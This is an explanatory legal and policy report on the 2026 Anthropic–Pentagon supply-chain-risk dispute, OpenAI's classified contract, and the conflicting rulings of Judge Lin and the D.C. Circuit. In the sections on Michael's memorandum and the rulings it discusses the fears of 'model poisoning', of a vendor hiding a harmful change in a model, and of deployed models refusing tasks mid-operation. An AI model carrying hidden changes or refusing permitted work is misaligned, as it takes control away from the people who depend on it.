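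The administration was still divided in September. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the department's blacklisting of Anthropic after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

### What did OpenAI agree to?

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. That morning its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the contract, so more of its wording is public than that of Anthropic's contract.

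The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused. It also sets limits, most of which refer to existing rules. Under its weapons clause, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Anthropic wanted a restriction that applied regardless of department policy. The department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike, so OpenAI's clause may forbid little by itself.

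The original clause on surveillance had a similar weakness. It barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but only "as consistent with" the listed laws and directives. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that the department could change its policies, and that intelligence powers already allowed some of the surveillance OpenAI said it had prohibited. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published text best supports this for the weapons directive, which it cites by date, but it gives no date for "Department policy".

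After a backlash, OpenAI and the department added stronger language to their deal on March 2. It forbids the department to use the models "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking "through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This addresses Amodei's concern about purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Altman conceded that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

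The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for dispute. An analyst searching a large foreign dataset might unintentionally collect information about thousands of Americans, and Anthropic had warned about this kind of accident. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's changing explanations had raised further questions about how far the company would go to meet the government's wishes.

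OpenAI's safeguards were stronger in practice than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, operates its own safety software and has security-cleared staff working with the department. OpenAI said this would let it check whether the department was keeping to the limits, whereas Anthropic had handed over a finished model and relied on the contract. The cloud requirement also makes it harder to put the model inside a weapon that must work without a connection. But a cloud model could still choose targets for a connected weapon, so OpenAI's claim that its deployment rules out autonomous weapons is too confident.

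The revised agreement weakens the department's case against Anthropic on surveillance. Within days of punishing Anthropic, the department accepted a written limit on domestic surveillance from OpenAI that also covered purchased data. The department could reply that OpenAI's clause begins "consistent with applicable laws" and so only restates its legal duties, but then the clause would protect Americans less than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to get such a deal, and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company.

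### Reactions

Senators from both parties criticized the department. Thom Tillis, a Republican, said before the deadline that the Pentagon was handling the dispute unprofessionally. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, questioned whether politics rather than careful analysis was driving the decision. After the formal designation, Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, called it a misuse of a power meant for technology controlled by adversaries.

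Former officials made similar objections. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and retired military leaders expressed concern about the designation in a letter to Congress. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, thought Anthropic's two limits were reasonable and that language models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons.

Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, Townhall reported. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were still bitter. In an internal note, Amodei had attacked OpenAI's conduct and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". He apologized for the note on March 5, after it leaked.

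The department had prominent supporters in the technology industry. Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued that elected leaders rather than corporate executives should set the rules for the military. Elon Musk also sided with the administration, though his company xAI stood to gain from Anthropic's removal.

Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred using AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He overstated the rules on weapons, because the department's directive permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael said. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed his company's revised contract but said, in a comment quoted by TechRadar, that people's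 safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

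## Was the designation lawful?

On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin set aside the designation made under Section 3252, but on September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation made under Section 4713.

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lawfare explained that a company excluded under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can hear that challenge. Anthropic could challenge the Section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, in district court. It filed both cases on March 9.

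The laws also define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "manipulate", among other acts |
| What they might do it to | A national security system | Information technology more generally |
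| Possible effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system | To "deny" the product's function, among other effects |
| Status in December 2026 | Set aside | In force |

### Michael's memorandum

The department's reasons for both designations come largely from four pages that Emil Michael wrote on March 2. He called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", meaning the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

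Michael then described how a manageable business negotiation had become "an unacceptable national security threat". In his account, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for a role in approving operations. He said Anthropic then began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that its leaders finally questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

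If Anthropic could switch Claude off during a battle, the department would have had good reason to remove it, whatever the company's intentions. But most of Michael's account of the rising risk concerns how Anthropic negotiated and what it said in public, so Anthropic could use the memorandum as evidence of retaliation.

### The interim rulings

According to the law firm Jones Walker, Lin granted the March 26 injunction, a temporary order pending her final decision, because she found that Anthropic would probably win its free speech, due process and administrative law claims. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, but did not ask it for an emergency stay.

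The D.C. Circuit was less receptive. On April 8 it refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order denied Anthropic's request for a stay, though Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called it a "stay" and "a resounding victory for military readiness", Fox News reported.

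The panel also hinted in its order at how it saw the facts. The judges called a refusal by Anthropic the "impetus" for the designation, according to the text reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They also asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, a question that turned out to be important (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026).

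### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on summary judgment, which a court can grant without a trial when nobody disputes the facts that matter. By then the government had abandoned Michael's March 17 claim to the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor into deployed models.

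That left "model poisoning", the fear that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future Claude. Lin answered that the department tests each version and decides when to deploy it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust the company.

The First Amendment forbids the government from retaliating against protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government did not contest the deterrent effect. On motive, Lin relied on the hostile language in the two posts, the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum, and the timing, since the punishment began one day after Amodei's public refusal.

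The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech. It argued that a private refusal would have created the same risk, and pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without any penalty. Lin replied that the department had accepted the same restrictions for two years. She found no sign in the record that officials distrusted the company before the negotiations became public. She also noted that the government said it feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", which would mean that Anthropic could not have removed the danger by signing.

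The government has more freedom to act in response to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by the general public. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because the measures reached far beyond the government's own contracts, and that Anthropic would have won even if it had applied. Lin tested how far the government's argument went at a hearing on July 30, which Parloff (2026) covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

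**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected right. Damage to a company's reputation does not trigger this requirement by itself, but Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin drew on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That case involved a company the government had labeled a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that the government had to disclose its unclassified evidence and hear the company's answer before applying the label, unless it could show a particular need for haste. Lin saw no such need here, and she thought a hearing would have let Anthropic correct the department's misunderstanding about access.

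Lin read the definition in Section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks, not a contract term that a supplier defends openly. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared attacks through a globalized technology industry. The department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or being stubborn about terms.

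Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law and the department's rules require. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but there is no discussion of any in the record or in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, though it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded procedural errors but called them harmless, and Lin disagreed.

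**Arbitrariness.** Agencies must give genuine reasons for what they do. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The only earlier document offered in support, a contractor's due diligence report from February 26, contained no evidence of the supposed risks. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, given the haste, the missing steps and the changing explanations. She added that Michael's optimistic email of March 4 reinforced this view, though her conclusion did not depend on it.

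Anthropic lost some claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using Claude, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on a claim about unauthorized sanctions, because the record showed they had taken only interim steps. Several others, such as the Social Security Administration, had done nothing. These defeats mattered little to Anthropic because Lin had other grounds for blocking both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

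### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Trump appointed both. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that they had sounded skeptical of Anthropic at the argument in May, where Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

Katsas relied on the broader wording of Section 4713. He reasoned that Anthropic is a "person" and shapes how Claude works by training it. If that training makes Claude refuse a task, Anthropic has "manipulated" the product so as to "deny" a function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

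This reading made the lack of a backdoor or remote "kill switch" much less important. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's ability to change Claude's behavior in each new version. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

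That sentence combines two different dangers. Anthropic cannot shut down a deployed Claude, but a deployed Claude can refuse a request because of how Anthropic trained it months earlier. Testing reduces the risk of refusal but doesn't remove it, since nobody can try every prompt a soldier might type. Lin gave this possibility little attention, perhaps because the government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

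The majority also let Hegseth choose "a clean break" over a slower inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Anthropic complained that the department had wrongly claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice, but the majority held that any such error was harmless. The department sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider, so in the majority's view an earlier response would have made no difference. The majority also rejected the constitutional due process claim, holding that the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic after the designation.

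On retaliation, the majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the department had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not because of its support for regulating AI.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, would have held that Anthropic's conduct fell outside Section 4713. The words around "manipulate" in the statute, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," describe hostile acts, so she concluded that "manipulate" must also mean something intentionally subversive and deceptive. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in its contracts. She wrote that Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

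She was also concerned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated itself.

The text partly supports each side. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which suggests that a risk need not involve malice. But every manufacturer decides what its product will and won't do. If that counts as manipulation, the definition covers almost everyone, and "sabotage" adds nothing to it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary and argued that Congress had described different threats when it considered the law.

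### One refusal under two definitions

Suppose Anthropic trains the next Claude to refuse to combine Americans' location records and browsing histories into personal profiles, and tells the department so when it delivers the model.

Under Section 3252, the department would have to show that an adversary might sabotage or subvert its systems. An announced refusal doesn't fit that description, because the department could confirm it in testing, then reject the new version or buy another company's model. If Anthropic hid the refusal, the argument for subversion would be much stronger, though the department would still have to show that the company was an adversary.

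Under Katsas's reading of Section 4713, Anthropic's announced refusal is enough for the statute to apply, because the company changed the product's design and denied the department a function. Its honesty and motive don't matter. Henderson would treat the same refusal as lawful and apply the statute only to hidden refusals.

The two courts could therefore both be right about their own statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But its own reading would apply well beyond Anthropic, because every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's safeguards are cloud-based, so it could deny the department a function more easily than Anthropic can. The main protection for such companies would be the secretary's own judgment about which risks are serious, and the majority gave the secretary wide latitude to make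 it.

### What the different laws do not explain

The two courts disagreed about retaliation partly because they were reviewing different actions, though both had Michael's memorandum before them. Lin considered the posts and the designation together, including a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic that no contract dispute could justify. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the department's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain, which a failed negotiation explains much more easily. The judges also focused on different speech. In its conclusion about motive, the D.C. Circuit majority referred to Anthropic's support for AI regulation, while Lin concentrated on the company's public criticism of the department during the talks.

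The remaining disagreement is over what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. His February 24 ultimatum is probably the best evidence for the majority, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses", regardless of its earlier public statements. That offer also weakens Lin's inference that signing would not have saved the company. But the ultimatum is a problem for the government too, because a real saboteur could sign and still poison a model. Michael's memorandum then counted Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the threat the company posed. The refusal seems sufficient to explain why Anthropic lost the department's business, but it explains less well why the department called the company a security risk. Lin's account fits the documents better on that point.

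The courts also disagreed about urgency. The majority's finding of harmless error doesn't directly contradict Lin, because Section 4713 has its own notice rules and Anthropic had received some form of hearing by September. The majority's view that the department had to act before hearing from Anthropic is harder to reconcile with hers. Both courts were judging the same few days in March, when the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

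### Reactions and the rehearing petition

The America First Policy Institute criticized Lin's ruling the next day. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer agreed with her that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security." But he thought she had given too little weight to the uncertainty that an essential supplier's conditions create for the military. Thayer had also filed the only outside brief supporting the government on the D.C. Circuit's docket.

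Anthropic had far more support there. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from 149 former judges, former senior national security officials, former secretaries of the military services, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had joined one of the briefs. On the day the D.C. Circuit's decision came out, CCIA expressed concern about it in a statement, *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026).

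On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It repeated its objection to the lack of advance notice and said the decision conflicted with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling.

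The court had not decided on the petition by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases is a small sample, and federal appeals courts rarely grant such petitions. Even if the court agrees to rehear the case, the Section 4713 designation will stay in force unless the judges suspend or overturn it.

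In California, the Section 3252 designation remains set aside. The government's Ninth Circuit appeal concerns the March injunction, and both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The government would normally have had 60 days to appeal Lin's August judgment as well, but it is unclear whether it has done so.
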